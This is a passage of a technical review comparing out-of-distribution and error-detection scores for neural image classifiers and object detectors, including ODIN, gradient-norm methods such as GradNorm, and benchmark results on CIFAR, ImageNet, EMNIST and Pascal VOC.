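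They tested two kinds of image network, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, and set each detector's threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each detector wrongly accepted. TinyImageNet contains photographs from 200 ImageNet classes.

| Network and training data | Unfamiliar images | Accepted by baseline (%) | Accepted by ODIN (%) | Baseline AUROC | ODIN AUROC |
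|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (cropped) | 34.7 | 4.3 | 0.953 | 0.991 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (cropped) | 67.8 | 17.3 | 0.830 | 0.971 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (cropped) | 38.9 | 23.4 | 0.929 | 0.942 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (cropped) | 66.6 | 43.9 | 0.820 | 0.908 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 | 47.2 | 0.890 | 0.898 |
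| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 0.761 | 0.767 |

The result in the first row, which the abstract reports, is one of the best. The gains were smaller for Wide ResNet, and ODIN barely helped a network trained on CIFAR-100 detect CIFAR-10 images, which are similar in style but show different classes.

ODIN also had an advantage over the baseline, which has no settings to tune. For each unfamiliar dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and chose the temperature T and nudge size ε that worked best on them, from ten temperatures and 21 nudge sizes. In practice, nobody can collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input in advance.

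Liang and colleagues reply that the choice of tuning data seems unimportant, and their cross-checks partly support this. When they tuned DenseNet on cropped pictures of scenes and tested it on resized TinyImageNet images, it accepted 14.9 per cent of them, compared with 7.5 per cent when tuned on the right dataset and 40.7 per cent for the baseline. The best perturbation size, ε, for the cropped scenes was zero, so temperature alone seems to account for the fall from 40.7 to 14.9 per cent, which is most of the improvement in this case. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) describes a later version that chooses ε without any unfamiliar data.

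Ordinary classification errors are also more common among images with low ODIN scores. Liang and colleagues divided the familiar CIFAR-10 images into the 80 per cent with the highest scores and the 20 per cent with the lowest. DenseNet classified up to 98.5 per cent of the first group correctly, but only about 82 per cent of the second. They didn't test whether ODIN detects such errors better than the plain softmax probability.

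### Is ODIN a measure of input uncertainty?

Liang and colleagues never use the term "input uncertainty". Oberdiek and colleagues probably applied it to ODIN because the method involves changing the input and looking at how the output responds. That tests sensitivity, since the change is a single calculated step whose size, ε, comes from tuning, not from the precision of a sensor. ODIN would give the same score to identical images from a poor camera and a good one.

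ODIN also uses sensitivity in the opposite way to methods that propagate sensor noise. Suppose two one-pixel images have the same top probability, and log S has a slope of 3 at the first and 1 at the second. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives log S a standard deviation of about 0.3 for the first image and 0.1 for the second, so the first prediction is more uncertain. An ODIN nudge of 0.1 raises log S by about 0.3 for the first image and 0.1 for the second, so the first image looks more familiar. Combining ODIN with a model of sensor noise therefore mixes two different quantities, which can give conflicting results for the same image.

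Kalita and Singh tested a more direct use of sensitivity. They made six mild changes to each image (rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and compression) and computed a consistency score from how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. On unaltered test sets, this score was worse at detecting errors than the top softmax probability for every family of models. For one group of networks, the AUROC was 0.057 lower, and the score took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

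They attribute this to the original output already containing most of the relevant information. If the top two classes score 10 and 5, a change in the image can alter the prediction only if it closes this gap of 5. The smallest change in the scores that closes it lowers the top score and raises the second by 2.5 each, which is a change of length 5/√2, or about 3.5. Whether a prediction flips thus depends on the gap and on how far the scores move. Among images with the same gap, how far the scores moved predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

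Consistency did add information when the confidence was unreliable. On images with added noise, it detected errors better than the gap did. Kalita and Singh also tried to distinguish normal images from ones altered to fool the network. The AUROC was 0.83 with the consistency score and 0.37 with the top probability, which is worse than chance because the network was often more confident on the altered images. The benefit on noisy images did not extend to other kinds of corruption, so it would be risky to add the score to a detector that has to handle all of them.

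### Testing scores on every kind of failure

Most of these methods were evaluated on different tests, which made it hard to tell which one to use. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared scores from several research areas on the same failures. The test data included ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape) and entirely new classes. The paper tested the largest class score before the softmax, but not ODIN or OpenMax.

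They argue that AUROC can rise when a method makes the classifier worse. If a method changes how the network is trained and causes many obvious mistakes, those mistakes are easy to detect, which raises the AUROC. They instead use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate of the remaining predictions as predictions are discarded one at a time, starting with the least confident. For example, if one of four predictions is wrong and has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 1/4, 0, 0 and 0, and the AURC is 0.06. If the wrong prediction has the highest confidence, the error rates are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and the AURC is 0.52.

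The table gives their results, multiplied by 1,000, for a network trained on CIFAR-100. Lower values are better. The results in the last three columns also cover images of new classes, which the network necessarily misclassifies. SVHN is a dataset of house number images.

| Score | Ordinary images | Corrupted | With CIFAR-10 | With TinyImageNet | With SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 70.2 | 289 | 312 | 321 | 533 |
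| Largest class score | 87.6 | 312 | 318 | 270 | 544 |
| Top probability, averaged over dropout runs | 67.0 | 269 | 311 | 318 | 546 |
| Average entropy of dropout runs | 72.5 | 274 | 313 | 308 | 544 |
| Mutual information from dropout | 76.9 | 282 | 313 | 302 | 535 |

The largest class score was the best of these on TinyImageNet, but it was clearly worse than the softmax probability on ordinary and corrupted images. Jaeger and colleagues found that, across all the datasets, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of failures. Scores designed for out-of-distribution detection had an advantage mainly when the new images were very different from the training data.

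Dropout often improved the results, though partly by making the classifier more accurate. ConfidNet trains an extra output to predict whether the classifier is right. It had a better AUROC than dropout on ordinary CIFAR images, but dropout had a better AURC because its classifier made fewer errors.

The dropout rows also test whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates have different uses. If they do, average entropy should work best on ordinary images and mutual information on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed the first prediction but found no consistent sign of the second. This is evidence against the practical value of separating the two estimates, at least when they are computed with dropout.

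They also found a rounding problem that can make the baseline look worse than it is. Many high softmax probabilities round to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit format, which destroys their order. On CIFAR-10, the baseline's AUROC for detecting a large pretrained network's errors was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, a new score could appear to beat the softmax by a wide margin only because it avoids the rounding.

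Consistent with this, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) concludes that neither a score's calibration nor its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably indicates how well it detects errors.

### Which score for which network

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) extended this protocol to 22 scores, again without ODIN or OpenMax. It sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training data in the feature space of a separate image model. Scores based on softmax probabilities were again the best at detecting errors, but the best scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs depended on the network.

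| Task | Small network trained from scratch | Pretrained vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Softmax probabilities | Softmax probabilities |
| Near unfamiliar images | Class scores before the softmax | No clear winner |
| Middle and far unfamiliar images | Mostly distances and angles between features | Mostly how badly a simplified model reconstructs the features |

They then tried to predict which scores would suit a network from the geometry of its features, such as how tightly each class's features cluster, without using any unfamiliar data. Predictions learned on one small network worked well on another, and the resulting shortlists of scores came 55 to 80 per cent closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single score did. On ImageNet networks and vision transformers, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. There is still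 no dependable way to choose a score for a new type of network.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think the problem goes beyond the choice of score. A softmax score measures doubt about which known class is right, and a distance between features measures how unusual the network's internal response is. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features it uses to tell dogs from cats. A familiar photograph that contains several objects can get a low score because more than one label is right. In the paper's tests, softmax-type scores distinguished such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

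This matters less for error detection, where a score should pick up doubt between known classes, but more when scores are combined in the hope of covering every case. Li and colleagues added a softmax score to a feature distance and found that the sum beat either score alone on some networks and datasets but had no clear advantage on others. In *ShiftGuard*, adding a feature distance to two softmax scores made error detection worse, though this was a single run. By contrast, *VOLTA* (2026) describes a method by Xia and Bouganis that supplements softmax confidence with other information. The method matched or beat softmax confidence alone at separating correct predictions from unfamiliar inputs.

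Li and colleagues also doubt that Bayesian methods can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. Training on more data from the same distribution narrows the posterior and shrinks epistemic uncertainty, but unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In their experiment, out-of-distribution detection got worse as the training set grew. However, they made only the last layer Bayesian and kept the features fixed. In a fully Bayesian network, some combinations of weights might affect only the outputs for unfamiliar inputs, and training on familiar examples would leave those combinations uncertain.

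Kendall and Gal found that with more training data, the ratio of epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar images to that on familiar ones rose from 5.6 to 8.7 for segmentation but fell slightly for depth estimation.

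## Gradient scores tested on handwritten digits

ODIN uses gradients with respect to the pixels of an image. Oberdiek and colleagues instead use gradients with respect to the network's weights. Their score measures how strongly a training step on the network's own prediction would change the network. The procedure for one input is:

1. Run the network and find the class with the highest probability.
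2. Treat that class as the correct label and compute the cross-entropy loss.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss for every weight, but leave the weights unchanged.
4. Summarise the gradient of each layer, or of the whole network, in a few numbers.

The summaries include the sum of the absolute values (the absolute norm), the square root of the sum of squares (the Euclidean norm), the minimum, the maximum and the mean. Two others are skewness, which describes how lopsided the values are, and kurtosis, which describes how heavy their tails are. A large gradient means the network would have to change a lot to fit its own prediction better. Oberdiek and colleagues call this "re-learning-stress" and interpret it as uncertainty. They also hoped to gain information from all the layers, whereas softmax scores use only the last one.

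They suggest that such scores could be combined with input and model uncertainty, and describe the scores as "somewhat orthogonal" to classical uncertainty quantification. "Orthogonal" presumably means that the scores carry largely separate information, but they don't define the word, measure any overlap or test a combination. Testing the scores together with model uncertainty would have been easy, because they trained their networks with a dropout rate of 33 per cent and could have used Monte Carlo dropout.

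### The gradient in the last layer

In the last layer, the gradient has a simple formula. Let h be the features that enter the layer, W its weights and p the softmax probabilities. Let g be the one-hot label, which is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. The loss changes with the score of class k at the rate pₖ − gₖ, and that score changes with the weight Wₖⱼ at the rate hⱼ. The gradient is therefore

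∂L/∂Wₖⱼ = (pₖ − gₖ) · hⱼ

Squaring these values, adding them up and taking the root gives

‖∇L‖₂ = ‖p − g‖₂ · ‖h‖₂

The Euclidean norm of the gradient is thus the distance between the probabilities and the one-hot label, multiplied by the norm of the features. If the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the difference p − g is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with length 0.374. The score is then 1.87 for a feature norm of 5 and 0.75 for a feature norm of 2. Two inputs with the same softmax output can therefore get different scores, but only if their feature norms differ.

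The absolute norm is even closer to the softmax baseline. The predicted class contributes 1 minus the top probability to the absolute values of p − g, and the other classes together contribute the same amount. The absolute norm of the gradient is then

‖∇L‖₁ = 2 · (1 − top probability) · ‖h‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. A threshold on this score differs from a threshold on the top probability only through the factor ‖h‖₁.

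Earlier layers are more complicated. By the chain rule, the gradient for any weight w in the network is

∂L/∂w = Σₖ (pₖ − gₖ) · ∂zₖ/∂w

where zₖ is the score of class k before the softmax. The slopes ∂zₖ/∂w describe how sensitive the class scores are to that weight. They could contain information that is missing from both the softmax output and the final features, so the hope of learning something from earlier layers was reasonable.

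### Confident errors

The factor p − g appears in every layer and is close to zero whenever the network is confident, even if the prediction is wrong. The table compares an uncertain prediction with a confident one for a feature norm of 5.

| Probabilities | Length of p − g | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.374 | 1.87 |
| (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005) | 0.0012 | 0.006 |

If the confident prediction is wrong and the second class is correct, the gradient for the correct label would have a norm of about 7.1. This would be a clear warning, but computing it requires knowing that label. With the predicted label, the score is about 300 times lower than for the hesitant prediction, and the features would have to be 300 times larger to make up for this. Gradient scores of this kind therefore tend to miss the same confident errors as the softmax baseline.

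An ensemble may catch such an error if its other members predict something else, which is a reason to combine the two methods. However, all the members may make the same confident mistake.

### Single scores on EMNIST

Oberdiek and colleagues tested the scores on EMNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits and letters. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers on 60,000 digits, kept 20,000 for validation and tested on 200,000. For unfamiliar images, they used 20,000 letters, CIFAR-10 photographs converted to greyscale, and 20,000 images of uniform random noise. They repeated the experiment with ten networks, each with different starting weights and a different random split of the digits.

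The table gives the average AUROC for distinguishing correctly classified digits from misclassified digits or from each kind of unfamiliar image. Values here and in the rest of this section are percentages because many of the differences are small.

| Score | Misclassified digits | Letters | CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 97.82 | 87.62 | 99.13 | 92.95 |
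| Softmax entropy | 97.74 | 88.44 | 99.42 | 93.52 |
| Absolute norm of gradient | 97.77 | 87.22 | 98.07 | 90.66 |
| Euclidean norm of gradient | 97.78 | 87.27 | 98.34 | 91.05 |
| Minimum of gradient | 97.78 | 87.30 | 98.32 | 90.50 |
| Maximum of gradient | 97.70 | 86.92 | 98.34 | 87.05 |

For misclassified digits, all six scores were within 0.12 points of each other, which is unsurprising because the last-layer gradient depends closely on the softmax output. For unfamiliar images, entropy did better than every gradient score. Its lead was 1.1 points on letters and 2.5 points on noise, but the noise results varied so much between networks that the 2.5-point lead could be due to chance.

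### Meta-classifiers

A score that is no better than entropy by itself can still add information when combined with it. To test this, Oberdiek and colleagues trained several meta-classifiers on the validation digits to predict whether the main network was right, using the entropy and every layer's gradient summaries as inputs.

The simplest meta-classifiers were logistic regressions, which multiply each score by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum to a probability. One version, the LASSO, penalises large weights and tends to set many of them to zero. Its AUROC for letters was 89.34, 0.9 points above entropy alone, with standard errors of about 0.2 points. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the gradients add information. But for misclassified digits, the best regression scored 97.79, slightly below the 97.82 for the top softmax probability. Regression without a penalty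 did much worse, scoring only 80.26 on CIFAR-10.

They also tried a small neural network with 15 hidden units as the meta-classifier. They trained one version on digits alone and another on digits plus 200 images each of uniform noise, CIFAR-10 and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. The other unfamiliar images were letters in various fonts, from notMNIST, and normally distributed noise.

| Images to detect | Top softmax probability | Entropy | Meta-classifier, digits alone | Meta-classifier with unfamiliar examples |
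|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified digits | 97.84 | 97.74 | 94.59 | 96.68 |
| Omniglot | 97.84 | 98.05 | 94.38 | 97.84 |
| notMNIST | 95.24 | 95.41 | 85.90 | 94.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.03 | 99.24 | 81.19 | 99.09 |
| Normal noise | 94.49 | 94.36 | 56.09 | 98.17 |
| Uniform noise | 93.87 | 94.31 | 86.77 | 94.42 |
| All unfamiliar images | 95.83 | 96.04 | 80.55 | 96.64 |

The version trained on digits alone did far worse than entropy, although entropy was one of its inputs. On normal noise it was barely better than chance. It had probably learned a rule for digits that failed when the gradients were very different. Adding only the 200 images of uniform noise to its training data raised the score for all unfamiliar images from 80.55 to 95.49.

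With all 600 unfamiliar examples, the meta-classifier reached 96.64 and beat entropy by 0.6 points. But this gain came almost entirely from the images of normal noise. Entropy alone was better on Omniglot, notMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the meta-classifier had trained on examples from two of them. The meta-classifier was also worse than both simple scores at detecting misclassified digits.

The comparison also favours the meta-classifier, since the simple thresholds used no unfamiliar examples. A fairer test would train the same small network on the softmax probabilities, with the same 600 examples but no gradients. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the gradients and how much from the examples.

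### Labels that match no class

Computing the gradient for a different label can avoid the problem with confident errors. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use a "confounding label" that marks every class as correct. No ordinary prediction fits this label, so the gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident. They expected the gradient to be larger for unfamiliar inputs, because the network would have to learn new features as well as the confounding label.

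A small detector took the squared gradient norm of each group of weights as input. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 99.8, compared with 88.3 for the top softmax probability and 94.9 for ODIN. Its AUROC fell to 93.2 on TinyImageNet, where a method based on distances between features reached 99.7.

The detector trained on 40 per cent of the familiar and unfamiliar images in each comparison, so these results show how well gradients can identify a kind of unfamiliar image already seen in training. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, retrained the detector with random noise instead of real unfamiliar images. It then mistook about 15 percentage points more unfamiliar images for familiar ones than their own method did, when both were set to accept 95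 per cent of familiar images.

Lee and AlRegib also used the detector to distinguish clean images from corrupted ones, which they associate with aleatoric uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was above 99.7 for every corruption they reported, even at the mildest level. On traffic signs with mild noise, it was only 50.2, about the same as guessing. A network can be justifiably confident in its classification of a slightly blurred image, so detecting corruption well would not show that the score measures the network's uncertainty about its answer.

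### GradNorm

The method of Huang and colleagues, called GradNorm, needs no detector and no unfamiliar examples. It uses a uniform label, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C, and takes the absolute norm of the gradient in the last layer. By the same derivation as before, the score is

GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ · Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|

A high score now indicates a familiar input, because confident predictions are far from uniform. The second factor is 0.73 for probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and 1.33 for (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005). The score therefore still does not flag confident errors.

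Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a large ImageNet network with four sets of unfamiliar images. The table shows the average share of unfamiliar images that each score wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores, so it is high if any class score is high.

| Score | Wrongly accepted (%) | AUROC |
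|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| ODIN | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| Energy | 71.0 | 82.7 |
| Size of features alone | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Distance from uniform alone | 73.2 | 81.7 |
| GradNorm | 54.7 | 86.3 |

The product of the two factors did much better than either factor alone, so here the size of the features added useful information beyond the softmax output.

Huang and colleagues also tried the predicted label, as in the 2018 score. On one of the four sets, photographs of scenes, about 95 per cent of the images were wrongly accepted, 48 percentage points more than with the uniform label. Random guessing would give the same rate. They attribute the difference between the labels to the uniform label's use of information about all the classes.

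The formulas suggest another reason. Familiar images were usually found to have larger features. With the uniform label, p − g is also larger for familiar images, so both factors raise their scores. With the predicted label, p − g is smaller for familiar images, which offsets their larger features. For example, a familiar image might have a p − g of length 0.2 and a feature norm of 10, and an unfamiliar one a p − g of length 0.4 and a feature norm of 5. Both would score 2, although each factor alone distinguishes them.

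GradNorm worked better with gradients from the last layer alone (average AUROC 86.3) than with those from all layers (81.1) or the first block alone (76.4). The average AUROC also fell as networks got bigger, from 84.6 for one ImageNet network to 78.9 for a version three times as wide. But a single norm over all layers is a crude summary, and a meta-classifier with a separate score for each layer might make better use of them. Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm only on detecting unfamiliar images, not ordinary errors.

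### Are the gradients necessary?

Both factors of GradNorm can be obtained from an ordinary run of the network, without computing gradients. Igoe, Chung and colleagues therefore argue in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) that GradNorm works because it combines features with outputs, and that other combinations should do as well or better. They compared several combinations on six pairings of small image datasets and on the same ImageNet test.

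One of their scores, ExGrad, is also based on gradients. It averages the size of the gradient over all possible labels, weighting each label by its predicted probability. In the last layer, this average equals twice the size of the features times the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ).

| Score | Uses gradients? | Small datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform | No | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| Energy | No | 91.0 | 82.7 |
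| Size of features × energy | No | 89.6 | 87.9 |
| GradNorm | Yes | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| ExGrad | Yes | 92.5 | 69.4 |

The best score in each column uses no gradients. Multiplying by the size of the features made detection worse on the small datasets but usually helped on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues say it is unclear why ExGrad did poorly on ImageNet. Part of the reason may be that its two factors work against each other, as they do in the predicted-label score.

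Measuring the size of the features differently raised the ImageNet result to 91.7. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is unfair, because the measure was chosen using the test data.

They also question Lee and AlRegib's explanation that a large gradient means the network lacks suitable features. A network can fit any label on one isolated input without learning new features, for instance by changing only its last layer. They therefore designed a score whose loss also includes one familiar example from each class, so the network must keep classifying those correctly to fit well. If missing features were the explanation, gradients from all layers should do better than those from the last layer alone. The average AUROC was 78.7 with all layers and 92.5 with only the last. The all-layer result varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 22 points, so this is fairly weak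 evidence against the explanation.

The lowest-ranked score in their comparison first averages the gradients of log pₖ over the predicted probabilities and then takes the norm. This average is exactly zero for every input, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The score should therefore have an AUROC of 50, but they report 72.5 with all layers and 74.1 with the last layer. Either rounding errors happened to differ between familiar and unfamiliar images, or the code did not implement the formula.

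The main argument doesn't depend on that result. It is mathematically certain for the last layer, where the gradient norm can be calculated from the features and outputs alone. For earlier layers it relies on experiments, which tested unfamiliar images, not misclassified ones. The improvement that Oberdiek and colleagues found on letters, using gradients from every layer, is compatible with this argument.

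*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) defends the use of confounding labels, reporting that the gradient norms of individual layers distinguish unfamiliar images better than the loss or the size of the activations. This result doesn't address Igoe and colleagues' claim, which was about features and outputs in combination.

*Introspective Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) used last-layer gradients to improve the predictions themselves. They computed gradients that contrast the predicted class with every other class, then trained a second network to classify the image from those gradients. According to their analysis, the gradients add no information for images like the training data. On noisy images, they report that the second network was 4 per cent more robust and 42 per cent less prone to calibration errors. Since last-layer gradients depend only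 on features and outputs, this gain must come from how the second network uses that information.

### Direction instead of size

A gradient also has a direction, which its norm ignores. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, use the fact that in a well-trained classifier, inputs from the same class have similar gradients. With ten classes, the gradients of familiar inputs therefore lie close to a space with about ten dimensions, even if the network has millions of weights. Their method works as follows:

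1. For each class, average the gradients of the training examples. These are gradients of the class scores, not of a loss.
2. Find the main directions in which these averages differ.
3. For a new input, compute the share of its gradient's length that lies along these directions, after subtracting the overall average. A low share means that the input is unfamiliar.

For example, if familiar gradients vary only along the first axis and a new gradient is (3, 4), the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The gradient (6, 8) gets the same score, so the size of the gradient doesn't matter. The method uses no loss, so the factor p − g doesn't appear, and a confident prediction doesn't automatically look safe. But a misclassified image would still look safe if its gradient resembled those of the wrong class.

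GradPCA had the highest average AUROC across six networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. On one CIFAR-100 network pretrained on a larger image collection, it scored 94.0, compared with 82.1 for the top softmax probability. A method that applies a similar analysis to the network's features instead of its gradients scored 95.4, so the gradients were again unnecessary on this network.

Seleznova and colleagues found that such geometric methods tended to do best on networks with this kind of pretraining. Methods based on signs of abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence, were more competitive on networks trained from scratch.

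Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, report that the gradient directions that would strengthen the predicted class are fairly consistent near a familiar input but conflict near an unfamiliar one. Their method suppresses the features that account for the unfamiliar input's high confidence and estimates the new output without running the network again.

### Curvature

Another approach uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this curvature with respect to the weights. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was 203 on familiar images, 1,228 on similar but unfamiliar ones and 3,417 on very different ones. Computing the weight curvature for each image is too slow for practical use, so their method, FOLD, uses the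 curvature of the energy score with respect to the final features.

If wₖ is the vector of last-layer weights for class k, FOLD's score works out as

Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ‖² − ‖Σₖ pₖwₖ‖²

This is the spread of the weight vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If the vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, it would equal 1 − Σpₖ², the output factor in ExGrad. It would then be 0.46 for probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and only 0.002 for (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005).

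Park and colleagues recognise that the curvature vanishes when large features make the softmax nearly certain. To counter this, they divide the features by a power of their norm before computing the class scores. This works like a softmax temperature that is higher for inputs with larger features.

The rescaling seems to matter more than the curvature. On CIFAR-10, it raised FOLD's AUROC from 89.7 to 92.5, but it also raised the plain softmax probability's AUROC from 89.8 to 92.0. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, a moderate rescaling raised FOLD's AUROC from 87.8 to 88.7, while dividing by the full norm reduced it to 62.2.

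FOLD averaged 87.2 across four training datasets, compared with 84.4 for the softmax probability and 86.2 for a method based on the nearest training examples in feature space. When Park and colleagues chose the amount of rescaling automatically, using only familiar images, FOLD's average was also 86.2. Such small differences are a poor guide to performance on other data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared 40 detection methods on similar tests and found none consistently the best.

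*CORE* (2026) is closer to what Igoe and colleagues recommended. It splits the features into a part that carries the network's confidence and a remainder that doesn't affect the class scores. It scores each part, puts the two scores on a common scale and adds them. The sum had the highest average AUROC, 84.9, across five combinations of network and dataset, and came first in three of them.

In the benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, softmax-based scores did best on ordinary errors, and GradNorm was rarely among the best scores for unfamiliar images either. On vision transformers, GradNorm was in the leading group in one comparison. This rose to four when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed feature directions that were unusual for the predicted class. They found that gradient scores do relatively better when each class's features are less tightly clustered.

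## Gradient scores added to dropout and ensembles in object detection

Oberdiek and colleagues suggested combining gradient scores with model uncertainty but didn't try it. Vasudevan, Sethy and Roshan Ghias (2019), in *Towards Better Confidence Estimation for Neural Models*, combined the two for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. One of their tasks was to decide which of 1,300 intents a user's request expressed. They trained several networks and measured how far each one's class probabilities were from the ensemble's average. They also summarised the gradients for the predicted label and averaged these summaries over the networks. A set of decision trees used these measures and the softmax probability to predict whether the answer was right.

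They separately summarised the gradients of the embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers, and called the result a measure of "input uncertainty". If the predicted class is used as the label, the gradient for a word's numbers is the one that ODIN computes for pixels, with the sign reversed and a temperature of 1. This gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to the words, and it would be the same whether the assistant had heard them clearly or guessed them.

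The correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.65 with the softmax probability to 0.78 with the combined model. On the harder task of rewriting failed requests, it rose from 0.43 to 0.54. But Vasudevan and colleagues give no results for the ensemble features without the gradients, so we can't tell how much the gradients contributed.

Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*. Object detectors are networks that draw a box around each object in an image and name the object.

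### One gradient per box

A detector gives each box a position, a size, class probabilities and usually a score for how likely the box is to contain an object. It produces a fixed number of boxes, often 100,000 or more, and discards most of them. First it drops the boxes with low scores. Then it applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all boxes of the same class that overlap heavily with it, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

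All the boxes depend on the same weights and contribute to the same loss. Using the final list of boxes as the label, as one would use the predicted digit, gives a single gradient for the whole image, which can't distinguish a real pedestrian from a false one in the same picture. If only one box is the label, the loss counts every other detection as a mistake, so the gradient mostly shows how the network would have to change to stop detecting the other objects. Comparing the box only with itself also fails, because its position error is zero and so is the gradient of that error.

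Riedlinger and colleagues instead compare each final box with its "candidate boxes". These are boxes from the initial set that meet three conditions:

1. Their score is above a small threshold.
2. They have the same predicted class as the final box.
3. Their intersection over union (IoU) with the final box is at least 0.5.

Such boxes probably contain the same object. The loss treats the final box as correct and adds up the candidates' errors. Suppose the final box is 100 pixels wide. If two other candidates are 98 and 104 pixels wide, their squared errors are 4 and 16. If they are 99 and 101 pixels wide, both squared errors are 1. The gradient therefore tends to be larger when the candidates differ more.

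The main detector in the study, YOLOv3, has separate losses for position, score and class. Riedlinger and colleagues computed a gradient for each loss in each of the last two layers, which makes six gradients per box. They summarised each gradient by its minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, absolute norm and Euclidean norm, so every box had 36 gradient scores.

### The meta-classifier

They compared these scores with three other sets of features. For Monte Carlo dropout, they ran the end of the network 30 times with half of the units before the last layer switched off. For the ensemble, they trained five detectors. The features in both cases were the standard deviations of all the outputs for a box. The third set, MetaDetect, describes a single detector's output, including how much the overlapping boxes vary before non-maximum suppression.

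The meta-classifier used gradient boosting to predict whether a box was a correct detection. Gradient boosting builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A second boosted model predicted the box's IoU with the real object. Its performance is measured by the explained variance, R², which is 100 per cent for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

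| Dataset | Content | Images for training the detector | Images for the meta-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Everyday scenes, 20 classes | 16,550 | 4,952 |
| COCO | Everyday scenes, 80 classes | 118,287 | 5,000 |
| KITTI | Street scenes | 5,481 | 2,000 |

Riedlinger and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation on the images in the last column, splitting by image so that boxes from one image never appeared in both the training and test data. They set the score threshold very low, which left about 150 boxes per image. On Pascal VOC, there were about ten false boxes for every correct one.

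### How much the gradients added

The table gives the results for YOLOv3 in per cent.

| Features | VOC AUROC | COCO AUROC | KITTI AUROC | VOC R² | COCO R² | KITTI R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's score | 90.68 | 82.97 | 96.53 | 48.29 | 32.60 | 78.86 |
| Dropout | 96.72 | 89.04 | 97.60 | 61.63 | 43.85 | 82.10 |
| Ensemble | 96.87 | 88.97 | 97.98 | 61.48 | 43.53 | 84.18 |
| MetaDetect | 95.78 | 87.16 | 98.23 | 60.36 | 44.22 | 85.88 |
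| Gradient scores | 95.80 | 88.07 | 98.04 | 62.50 | 44.90 | 85.40 |
| Dropout, ensemble and MetaDetect | 97.66 | 91.14 | 98.56 | 69.38 | 54.07 | 87.78 |
| All four | 97.95 | 91.65 | 98.74 | 72.26 | 56.14 | 88.80 |

Adding gradient scores to all the other scores raised the AUROC by 0.2 to 0.5 points and the explained variance by 1 to 3 points. On Pascal VOC, the share of pairs of correct and false boxes ranked in the wrong order fell from 2.34 to 2.05 per cent, a reduction of about an eighth. The reduction was also about an eighth on KITTI, but only 6 per cent on COCO.

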